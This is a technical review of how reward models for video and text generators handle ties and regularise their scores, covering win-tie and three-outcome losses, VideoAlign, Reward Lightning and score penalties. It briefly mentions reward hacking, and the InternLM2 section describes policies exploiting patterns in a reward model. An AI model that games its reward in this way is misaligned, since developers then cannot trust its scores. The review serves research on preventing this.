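When Lian and colleagues trained the generator directly on VideoAlign's motion quality score, that score reached only 0.1607, less than half of what it reached when they trained with the win-tie reward model instead. They conclude that their own reward model gives better guidance. But the result is odd, because training directly on a score is normally the surest way to raise it, even if the videos get worse. The low score suggests that the VideoAlign run had not progressed very far, or that results vary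 a good deal between runs. Either would make the other motion-quality figures harder to interpret.

For semantic alignment, the team trained HunyuanVideo separately with their own reward model and with VideoAlign's score for how well a video matches its prompt. On the older benchmark VBench, the semantic score rose from 0.7334 to 0.7544 with their model and to 0.7421 with VideoAlign's. They didn't train a generator with a plain-loss version of their reward model for this dimension, so these results don't isolate the effect of ties.

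### Advantages during training

Lian and colleagues examined the mechanism behind the win-tie loss as well as its effect on final scores. In a histogram of the reward models' scores, passing videos cluster more tightly at the high end with the win-tie loss than with the plain loss. The top-ranked videos in each group also had smaller group advantages during generator training.

This is the most direct evidence that ties reduce over-focus, but nobody labelled the videos in these groups, so we don't know whether the top-ranked ones were better than the rest. If some were, part of the reduction came from weakening a useful signal.

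Lian and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that smaller advantages make the policy's updates less variable. That can't be quite right if they compute advantages by the formula they give. GRPO keeps the average squared advantage at 1, so if the top video has a smaller advantage, others in the group must have larger ones, positive or negative. The ties still counter over-focus by spreading the training signal across more videos, but they don't reduce it overall.

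### Against a loss with three outcomes

Another way to use ties is to have the reward model predict three outcomes: the first video wins, the second wins, or they tie. VideoAlign's developers trained it in this way. Lian and colleagues compared such a loss with their own:

| Loss | Reward-model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.63% | 0.8693 | 0.1719 |
| Three outcomes | 77.78% | 0.8700 | 0.0690 |
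| Win-tie | 78.27% | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |

The three-outcome loss brought almost no gain in human fidelity over the plain loss, and motion quality was lower. The three-outcome and win-tie reward models differed in training data as well as loss, so the comparison doesn't establish that half-wins are the better way to treat ties. The three-outcome model trained on all the pairs that the win-tie model used, plus 150,000 ties between two failing videos.

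Lian and colleagues argue that ties between fails are harmful, because two failing videos can be bad to very different degrees. Pulling their scores together would teach the reward model to ignore the difference between a small flaw and a severe one. A generator that still fails often needs that difference to learn which of its failures are closer to success. The lower results might therefore come entirely from the extra pairs. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the pairs, someone would have to train the three-outcome loss on ties between passes only, or add the ties between fails to the win-tie loss.

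### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the comparison between the plain and win-tie losses. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) cites the work only in a sentence on reward hacking.

The same lead authors didn't describe using ties in their next project, *Euphonium* (Zhong, Lian and colleagues, 2026). They again collected pass/fail labels, this time on 200,000 videos, and trained their reward models on pairs of one pass and one fail with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The project addressed a different problem, how to steer the generator towards high-scoring videos while it explores, so the choice doesn't show that they had lost confidence in ties.

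In the later project by Zhong and colleagues, HunyuanVideo's human fidelity score rose from 0.833 to 0.881 with DanceGRPO, the same training algorithm as before, and to 0.889 with their new method. These gains of 0.048 and 0.056 are close to the 0.057 achieved with the win-tie loss in the earlier experiment, and far above the 0.027 from the plain loss there. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the later project's labels concerned visual quality and motion fidelity, and other settings may have differed too. Still, a plain reward model can evidently support a gain of this size, and differences between set-ups can matter as much as the choice of loss.

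*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the original work, presents a method for speeding up video generators. It reports that the plain Bradley-Terry loss often leaves sizeable margins between videos that annotators called equal. This agrees with the diagnosis behind the win-tie loss, but the paper's own reward model uses the three-outcome loss instead of treating ties as half-wins.

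## Modelling a tie as a third outcome

The win-tie loss fits ties into a two-outcome model by counting each tie as half a win for each side. By 1970 statisticians had worked out an alternative that gives wins, losses and ties their own probabilities. Developers of video reward models were using this alternative before Lian and colleagues proposed the win-tie loss.

### Two models of a tie

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first of these models in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that a judge whose senses aren't sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. In their model the judge perceives the difference Δ between two scores with some random noise, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold, log θ. This gives

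$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \log\theta),$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1)\,P(\text{win})\,P(\text{loss}).$$

With θ = 1 the threshold is zero, so ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With θ = 5 the threshold is 1.61 points.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a rule about choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a win against a loss equal the ratio of the two strengths, e^Δ. Davidson wanted this to remain true when ties are possible, which it doesn't in the Rao-Kupper model. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

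$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}.$$

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend this to comparisons of more than two items.

If we choose ν = 4, both models give equally good outputs the same chance of a tie, but they differ once one output is ahead:

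| Margin | Rao-Kupper, θ = 5: win | Tie | Loss | Davidson, ν = 4: win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

At a margin of 2, a win is 7.4 times as likely as a loss in Davidson's model and about 23 times as likely in the Rao-Kupper model. Ties also persist at much larger margins in Davidson's model, so a tie is weaker evidence that two outputs are equally good.

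### How strongly a tie pulls

The loss on a tied pair is minus the log of the tie's probability. For the Rao-Kupper model, that is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\log\theta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta-\log\theta) - \log(\theta^2-1).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the scores, so it disappears when we take the slope:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta+\log\theta) - \sigma(\log\theta-\Delta).$$

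The same calculation for Davidson's model gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}}{d\Delta} = \frac{\sinh(\Delta/2)}{2\cosh(\Delta/2)+\nu}.$$

If we set ν to zero, this becomes ½ tanh(Δ/2), which is the pull of the win-tie loss. Counting a tie as half a win for each side is therefore the limit of Davidson's model as ties become extremely rare. A larger ν weakens the pull, because it makes ties more probable under the model even when the outputs are unequal.

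| Gap between tied outputs | Half a win each | Rao-Kupper, θ = 5 | Davidson, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

The Rao-Kupper model pulls hardest on large score gaps in tied pairs, with a strength that approaches 1 instead of 0.5. But it also changes the loss on pairs with a winner to −log σ(Δ − log θ). This has the same form as the loss Meta used for Llama 2, with the required lead, log θ, set to 1.61 points. At a gap of 2, it pushes the winner and loser apart with a strength of 0.40, compared with 0.12 under the plain loss.

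The stronger push on wins offsets part of the stronger pull on ties. In the golden-light example with 30% ties, if the reward model meets the required lead by making quality worth 3.61 points instead of 2, the best weight for golden light is 0.45 points. That is close to the 0.49 we found with half-wins, so the two losses differ much less in this example than they might appear to from the table.

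### VideoAlign

The best-known use of the Rao-Kupper model for video is VideoAlign, whose reward model Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They used 12 video generators to produce 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, then paired the videos to make 182,000 comparisons. For each pair, three annotators chose a winner or declared a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt, and a reviewer settled disagreements. They then trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, setting θ to 5.

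They also trained a version with the plain loss and plotted both models' margins on held-out pairs. The plain version handled clear wins well but gave sizeable margins to many pairs that annotators had called ties. With the tie loss, the margins of tied pairs clustered near zero, while those of clear wins and losses stayed large. Annotators compared these videos directly, so the large margins on ties are better evidence that the plain version spreads out the scores of equally good outputs than margins between videos that merely share a pass label.

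The team measured accuracy on a benchmark of 26,500 pairs. One version of the test leaves out ties. The other counts a pair as tied when its margin falls below a threshold, and uses whichever threshold gives the model its highest accuracy.

| Dimension | Plain loss, ties included | Tie loss, ties included | Plain loss, ties excluded | Tie loss, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
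| Motion quality | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match with prompt | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Overall | 61.2% | 61.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

For visual and motion quality, the model trained with the tie loss recognised ties much better than the plain model but ranked the remaining pairs slightly worse. With ties included, random scores reach 59.1% accuracy on motion quality because nearly every pair is classed as a tie. The plain model did hardly better, even though it ranked 73.5% of the untied pairs correctly. Annotators also gave separate overall judgements, and for these, including ties made almost no difference to the comparison between the two models.

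VideoAlign's developers didn't report training a generator against the plain version, so their experiments don't show whether smaller margins on ties led to better videos. They warn that their reward model can still give high scores to videos that people find much worse. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, a loss that models ties as a third outcome did worse than the win-tie loss. However, they also labelled pairs of failing videos as ties, whereas VideoAlign's annotators could pick a winner when one bad video was clearly better than the other.

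### Reward Lightning

In July 2026, Cheng and colleagues used the same tie loss, again with a parameter of 5, for the reward model in Reward Lightning. Their 64,390 training pairs ranged from two videos by the same generator to a real video paired with a generated one.

They found that the tie loss, like the plain loss, keeps widening the margins of clear wins. Real videos were so easy to tell from generated ones that the model learned superficial signs of the difference, and became less sensitive to fine differences between generated videos. To stop this, they cap the margin of each easy pair:

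$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{easy}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(\Delta,\mu)\big),$$

where μ is a running average of the margins on hard pairs. Once an easy pair's margin exceeds μ, the pair has no further effect on training.

Accuracy with ties included was 62.2% without the cap and 72.2% with it. This suggests that ties alone didn't prevent the reward model from learning shortcuts. However, the loss printed in the paper for the full method contains only pairs with a winner, so it is unclear how the cap was combined with the ties. The paper also reports no version trained without ties, so the contribution of the tie loss is unknown.

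### Ties without a separate reward model

In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, developers train the policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. The method rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that each output's score becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for all outputs to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin. Developers can then apply any pairwise loss to these scores. They usually discard close pairs, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3.

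Chen and colleagues tested whether keeping such pairs helps. For each Chinese sentence, a translation model wrote 32 English versions, which the researchers graded with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest grades formed a tied pair. The researchers trained one policy on the clear pairs alone and three on both kinds. One of the three used the plain loss and treated the slightly better version in each tied pair as the winner. The other two used the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models respectively.

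They then measured margins on new sentences. These are the results with β = 0.1:

| Loss and training pairs | Average margin on clear pairs | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Plain, with tied pairs as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 |

With the plain loss on clear pairs, the scores of two nearly equal translations typically differed by more than the average gap between a good and a bad one. Treating tied pairs as wins shrank all margins roughly in proportion. Only the two tie models made the spread on tied pairs small compared with the average margin on clear pairs. This matters because GRPO, for example, would cancel a proportional reduction in all margins.

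The tie models reached about the same translation quality as models trained with the plain loss on clear pairs, but with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. A test on summaries gave similar results. The ties came from automatic measures, though, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with ties judged by people.

### Ratings and probabilities in place of one number

A reward model can also predict how likely an output is to deserve each of several ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this with ratings from 1 to 9. The reward model is a language model that takes in an answer and assigns a probability to each digit as the next token. The probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is then

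$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_{\text{chosen}}(s)\sum_{t<s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t).$$

Suppose the model gives both the chosen and the rejected answer a 50% chance of scoring 7 and a 50% chance of scoring 8. The chosen answer wins only if it scores 8 and the rejected one scores 7, which has a probability of 25%. Training raises this probability by moving the chosen answer's score towards 9 and the rejected answer's score towards 1.

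The scale caps every score, so the preferred answer can lead by at most 8 points. In a second version, answers are annotated as good, normal or bad, and training steers their ratings into the ranges 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. Two good answers can still get different ratings, but if both ratings stay in the good range, they differ by at most 2 points. This keeps some of the ranking among good answers, whereas the win-tie loss is designed to remove it.

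The researchers trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 preference pairs. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o's 71.3%. Replacing its loss with the plain Bradley-Terry loss lowered results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Adding the quality labels barely changed the average, which was 73.9%, but it reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%.

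The researchers turn the nine probabilities into a score by taking the average rating. Using the most likely rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because too many answers then tied, a case of score clustering. The average almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so GRPO could still magnify small differences among good answers. The published benchmarks measure ranking and calibration, so it is unknown whether these scores reduce over-focus when a policy trains on them.

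### When a tie means "I cannot tell"

The approaches need different information from annotators, and they get their ties in different ways:

| Approach | What annotators supply | What counts as a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Win-tie loss | Pass or fail for each output | Two passes |
| VideoAlign | Win, tie or loss for each pair | Annotators' own verdict |
| Reward Lightning | Ratings from 1 to 3 on three dimensions | Weighted totals at most 1 point apart |
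| Ratings from 1 to 9 | A winner for each pair, with optional quality levels | Nothing |

Two videos can tie in Reward Lightning without looking equally good. Motion and prompt match count double, so a video that is one step better in motion ties with one that is one step better in prompt match. A difference of one step in visual quality alone also counts as a tie. VideoAlign reports that annotators can often see a difference between two videos they have given the same rating, so inferring ties from separate labels is risky.

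Many datasets are collected without a tie option. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) analyse the case where annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but must pick a winner, and choose at random with equal probability when they would have declared a tie. With unlimited data, training with the plain loss then produces margins that are too small. With θ = 5, a true margin of 2 becomes 1.30, and the error can approach 0.96 for large margins. Counting each tie as half a win has the same effect, because half a win is the average result of the random choice. Liu, Ge and Zhu lacked human tie labels for their experiments, so they used language models to label ties.

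The Rao-Kupper model treats "I cannot tell" as evidence that two outputs are close in quality. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes the threshold as a judge's inability to tell two items apart. But a judge who doesn't know the subject may be unable to choose between two mathematical proofs even if one is wrong.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers. 36 prefer the first, 4 prefer the second and 60 say they can't tell. The best-fitting margin depends heavily on what we do with the 60:

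| Treatment of the 60 answers | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2.20 |
| Half a win for each side | 0.66 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 5 | 1.10 |
| Davidson, ν = 4 | 1.93 |

If the 60 people lacked the knowledge to judge, the other 40 are the best guide and the margin should be 2.20. If they understood both answers and found them almost equal, a smaller margin makes more sense. The counts are the same in both cases, so no formula based on them can distinguish the two. Developers could avoid the problem by giving annotators separate buttons for "equally good" and "I cannot tell", and treating only the first as a tie in training.

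Some comparisons also produce more ties than others for reasons unrelated to quality. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both tie models to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. With a single tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced them about a hundredfold. The video reward models use one fixed value for every pair of videos, which may suit some prompts much better than others.

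Ties can also be far more common than the original models assumed. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that statisticians developed these models for settings where ties are a minority and occur between near-equal players. In VideoAlign's benchmark, about 59% of the motion comparisons appear to be ties. Some of those pairs probably had equally good motion, while in others the annotators may not have noticed a difference.

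## Penalties on the size and centre of scores

To use a tie loss, developers must know which outputs are equally good, but several other methods need only ordinary pairs with a winner and a loser. Some of these methods penalise scores that are large or far from zero, and others stop margins from growing once they reach a target.

These methods can limit the average score, the most extreme scores or the spread among good outputs. Of these, only the spread among good outputs is directly related to over-focus. GRPO cancels any change that shifts or shrinks all the scores equally.

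### Centring each pair

The simplest penalty fixes the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine several reward models by taking, for example, the median of their scores for each answer. That makes no sense if one model happens to score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do. They therefore added a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each training pair:

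$$\eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2,$$

where η is a small weight. (The paper prints the term with a sign that would encourage large sums, evidently a slip.)

Scores of 3 and 1 receive a penalty of 16η. Scores of 1 and −1 receive none, and neither do scores of 50 and −50, because the penalty depends only on the midpoint of the pair. It therefore limits the average score but not how extreme the individual scores can be.

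The penalty can still reduce the spread among good outputs when each output appears in several pairs. If developers pair passes and fails at random, with scores $p$ and $f$, the average penalty is

$$\eta\left[(\bar p + \bar f)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{Var}(f)\right].$$

The second term is the within-class spread of the passes, even though no pair contains two passes. If a fail scores −3, a pass paired with it avoids the penalty only if it scores exactly 3, so all the passes paired with that fail move towards the same score. But the third term also pulls the fails together, which Lian and colleagues consider harmful.

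With ordinary preference data, centring can damage the ranking. Suppose four answers have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Centring each pair on zero gives scores of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the second-best answer scores below the third-best.

This may help to explain a negative result from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, a study of reward models for text and images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 preference pairs, and accuracy generally fell as they raised the weight of this penalty from 0 to 0.1. They therefore left the penalty out of their final model, which they trained on 2.8 million pairs with the plain loss. They judged the penalty only by accuracy on preference benchmarks, which can stay the same even when the spread of scores among good answers changes.

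Other developers can easily try the penalty in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library. The *TRL documentation* describes it as an option that is off by default, and gives an example weight of 0.01. Lambert observes that many regularisation techniques in RLHF appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

Centring that only shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount also can't change which answer a reward model ranks first. That ranking can be arbitrary. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. On preference data similar to the training data, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first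 more than half the time.

### The square of a mean or the mean of squares

Hong and colleagues centre a whole batch of scores at once. Their method, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, follows from their view that growing variation in the norm of the hidden state makes reward models unreliable on unfamiliar data. For a batch of $N$ scores, they add this penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\lambda\,\bar r^{\,2}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

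Hong and colleagues say that this penalises abnormal outliers, and they support the claim with a gradient proportional to each output's own score. But the gradient of the printed penalty is the same for every output in the batch:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\,\lambda\bar r^{\,2} = \frac{2\lambda\bar r}{N}.$$

The gradient they give belongs to a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores:

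$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\,\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2 = \frac{2\lambda r_j}{N}.$$

A batch with scores of 9, 3, 0 and −4 has a mean of 2. Penalising the square of the mean, which is 4, pushes all four scores down equally, so the −4 moves further from zero. The penalty reaches zero when the scores are 7, 1, −2 and −6, although they are as spread out as before. Penalising the mean of the squares, which is 26.5 for the original scores, pushes the 9 down three times as hard as the 3, leaves the 0 alone and pushes the −4 up.

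The two penalties differ by the variance of the scores, which is 22.5 here. The printed penalty therefore limits only the average, while the mean of squares also limits the extremes, the spread and the gap between good and bad outputs. If one output always beat another, penalising the mean of squares would reduce the optimal gap between their scores from infinity to 5.8 points with λ = 0.001 and to 3.9 with λ = 0.01.

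The table shows how much the choice matters in the golden-light example. It gives the points that golden light adds to a video's score when recognising quality is worth 2 points, assuming batches of 128 random pass/fail pairs and a network that can freely add a constant to every score.

| Penalty | Golden light, penalty weight 0.01 | Golden light, penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 1.28 |
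| Square of the batch mean | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Squared sum of each pair | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| Mean of the squared scores | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Penalising the square of the batch mean has almost no effect on the shortcut, because adding a constant to every score can bring the penalty to zero without changing any margin. A real network may be unable to shift all its scores by the same amount, so the penalty could still alter what it learns. But the claim that the penalty singles out outliers holds only when it applies to the mean of the squared scores.

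The paper doesn't make clear which penalty the team used in training, though the experiments offer some clues. In the conference version's abstract, Hong and colleagues still say that the penalty both centres each batch on zero and constrains abnormally large rewards.

### Four tests against a gold reward

Hong and colleagues first tested whether their penalty helps a reward model rank unfamiliar answers. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. For each of 51,200 prompts, ArmoRM chose between two answers, and smaller models were trained on these preferences. One test used other answers to the training prompts, written by the same group of chatbots. The other three used new prompts, answers from four new chatbots, or both.

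On familiar prompts and chatbots, the penalty changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the other tests, the reward models ranked four answers to each prompt, and the team measured agreement with the gold ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A τ of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

| Reward model | New prompts: plain / penalised | New chatbots: plain / penalised | Both new: plain / penalised |
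|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.616 / 0.620 | 0.512 / 0.525 | 0.507 / 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.684 / 0.685 | 0.560 / 0.562 | 0.557 / 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.679 / 0.702 | 0.620 / 0.640 | 0.609 / 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.705 / 0.720 | 0.592 / 0.599 | 0.587 / 0.611 |

The penalised model did better in all twelve comparisons, though the gains were tiny for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average gain in τ was 0.012, which means the penalised model ordered about 0.6% more of the pairs correctly. The team trained the reward models with four random seeds, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the pattern.

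These tests reveal little about over-focus, because τ is higher when a model reproduces the full gold ranking, including the order of nearly equal answers. Of the four reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues measured, ArmoRM was the most likely to score equally good answers differently. A reward model that correctly scored those answers as equal would not get a higher τ for doing so.

The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot on scores from two of the 3-billion-parameter reward models, one plain and one penalised. The gold reward kept rising throughout training with the penalised model, but levelled off in the second half with the plain one. This suggests that the penalty made the scores more reliable for answers the chatbot produced late in training.

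The scores in this experiment are also weak evidence that the penalty was on the square of the mean rather than the mean of squares. The policy's average score lay between about 1 and 3 with the plain reward model, and between about −0.75 and 1 with the penalised one. The centre moved towards zero but the range hardly shrank, as we would expect from penalising the square of the mean. However, λ was only 0.001, and at that strength a penalty on the mean of squares might not have narrowed the scores much either.

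### Less weight on style

A second set of results suggests that the penalty reduced a bias towards attractive presentation. Hong and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad answers. The better answer has the more attractive style in easy pairs, both answers have the same style in normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more attractive style in hard pairs.

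| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The paper attributes the rise in hard accuracy to better detection of subtle differences. But easy accuracy fell by almost as much, and normal accuracy also fell slightly. A simpler explanation is that the penalised models gave less weight to style, which helps when style is misleading and hurts when it is a useful clue. If the score margins are normally distributed, the advantage from style fell from about 0.63 to 0.38 standard deviations, or roughly 40%.

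This result matters for over-focus because style can separate the scores of two answers with equally good content, as golden light does for videos. Giving style less weight should bring those scores closer together, but RM-Bench doesn't test this directly because it contains no pairs of equally good answers.

The λ = 0 row comes from a model that the Skywork-Reward team had already published, so differences in training could affect that comparison. But Hong and colleagues trained the other three models themselves, and their hard accuracy rose steadily from 47.9% to 55.7% as the penalty increased.

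That trend is easier to explain if the penalty was on the mean of the squared scores. Once the scores average zero, the square of the mean has almost no gradient, so making its weight ten times larger should change little. The mean of squares would still pull every large score toward zero. Training both versions side by side would settle which one was used.

### Shorter answers, but a small gain in wins

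The abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a chatbot's answers. This is a relative gain. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot with each of two 8-billion-parameter reward models and got these results, with win rates adjusted for length:

| Chatbot | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
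| Trained with the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained with the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The difference between 8.41% and 9.02% is 0.61 percentage points, or 7% in relative terms. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 questions gave a simple win or loss, a win rate of 9% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The chatbot trained with the penalised reward model gave answers 40% shorter than those of the starting chatbot and 39% shorter than those of the chatbot trained with the plain model, differences far too large to be chance. This fits the RM-Bench results if length is one of the stylistic features to which the penalised model gives less weight. The experiment used the model with λ = 0.001, whose hard accuracy was 52.1%, as a compromise between accuracy on hard and easy pairs.

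The comparison has two weaknesses. The plain reward model was again the published Skywork-Reward model, so the penalty wasn't the only difference between the two reward models. Its scores also covered a wider range. During training, the policy's average score was between about −11 and −5 with the plain model, and between −1 and 1 with the penalised one.

That range matters because the team used RLOO, which generates two answers to each prompt and weights each by how far its score exceeds the other's. Subtracting the other score removes any constant added to both, but unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The team used the same KL penalty for both models, so if the plain model's scores were three times as widely spread, the KL penalty on its policy was effectively a third as strong. The team could have separated this effect from the quality of the scores by putting both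 models' scores on the same scale.

### A barrier at five points

Another way to prevent extreme scores is to make them impossible. The developers of InternLM2, an open language model, describe this approach in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024). They add a logarithmic barrier to the loss for each score $x$:

$$-\lambda\left[\log(x+5)+\log(5-x)\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.02.$$

The penalty grows without limit as a score approaches 5 or −5. Its gradient, which pushes scores back towards zero, has a size of 0.0017 at a score of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.20 at 4.9. Near zero, the penalty is approximately 0.0008 times the squared score, close to the weight of 0.001 that Hong and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

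The barrier limits extreme scores, but the developers added it to avoid retuning PPO for each reward model, since different models produce different ranges of scores. They report no comparison of policies trained with and without the barrier.

They also changed the ranking loss so that easy pairs count less. When the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the loss is 6% of the plain Bradley-Terry loss. If one answer always beat another and both scores could move freely, this weaker loss and the barrier would balance at a margin of about 3 points. Most scores should therefore stay well inside the limits.

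Whether a barrier reduces over-focus depends on how the network brings its scores within the barrier. In the earlier group of eight outputs, the four fails score 0 and the passes score 3, 3, 3 and 9. If the barrier lowered only the highest score, from 9 to 4.9, the top output's group advantage in GRPO would fall from 2.32 to 1.73, and that of each other pass would rise from 0.26 to 0.69. But if the network halved every score, the passes would score 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, and the advantages wouldn't change.

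The InternLM2 developers dealt with reward hacking separately. After each round of reinforcement learning, they compared early and late answers from that round to find patterns the policy had exploited. They then added preference pairs showing these patterns to the reward model's training data. Between 20 and 100 pairs were enough to largely stop a pattern. Unlike a limit on scores, this method can teach the reward model about flaws that appear only once the policy starts exploiting them.

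### Losses with a target margin

Developers can also stop margins from growing by replacing the Bradley-Terry loss. The hinge loss stops pushing once the preferred output leads by a required margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; m - \Delta),$$

where Δ is the margin. This limits the incentive to widen margins, but it doesn't pull back an output that is already too far ahead. If a fail scores 0 and $m$ is 2, passes at 2 and 9 both have zero loss.

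The hinge loss can nevertheless make a shortcut unnecessary. In the golden-light example with $m$ = 2, recognising quality already provides the full margin, so the best weight for golden light is zero. With $m$ = 3, quality provides only 2 of the 3 points, so the best weight is 1. The plain loss has no target margin, so it always favours the shortcut.

Label smoothing sets a target by treating every recorded choice as slightly uncertain. If ε is the probability we assign to the opposite choice, the loss becomes

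$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The label-smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of log((1−ε)/ε), which is 2.2 points for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Unlike the hinge loss, it pulls larger margins back towards this target. At ε = ½ the target is zero and the loss is the same as the win-tie loss, so a win-tie pair is a pair with a completely smoothed label.

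In the golden-light example, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the weight of golden light from 1.28 to 0.15 points without ties. With ε = 0.01 the weight is still 1.13, because recognising quality provides less than half of the target margin. Smoothing therefore limits extremes and can reduce the spread among good outputs, but the right amount of smoothing depends on how well the reward model recognises quality.

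*RRPO* (2025) uses label smoothing to counter overconfidence in a reward model for emotional speech. The model classifies recordings by emotion instead of comparing pairs, so smoothing moves some probability from the labelled emotion to the others. The method also uses two other forms of regularisation, and it targets the ambiguity of emotions rather than differences among equally good outputs. Zhu and colleagues ran label-softening experiments that are closer to preference training, but they didn't measure spread among good outputs either.

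The margin mean squared error, $(\Delta - m)^2$, is stricter still because it penalises any difference from the target margin $m$. With random pass/fail pairs, it includes the variance of the passes' scores, as the pairwise centring penalty does. Its drawback with ordinary preference data is that it sets the same target for a narrow win and an overwhelming one.

A normalised loss divides the scores by their overall size, so the reward model can't lower the loss by making them all larger. This doesn't limit how large the scores become, and it reduced accuracy considerably in the tests by Hong and colleagues. On new answers to new prompts, τ fell from 0.557 to 0.451 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On answers from new chatbots, the hinge loss did slightly better than the plain loss with both Llama models, but worse with both Qwen models.

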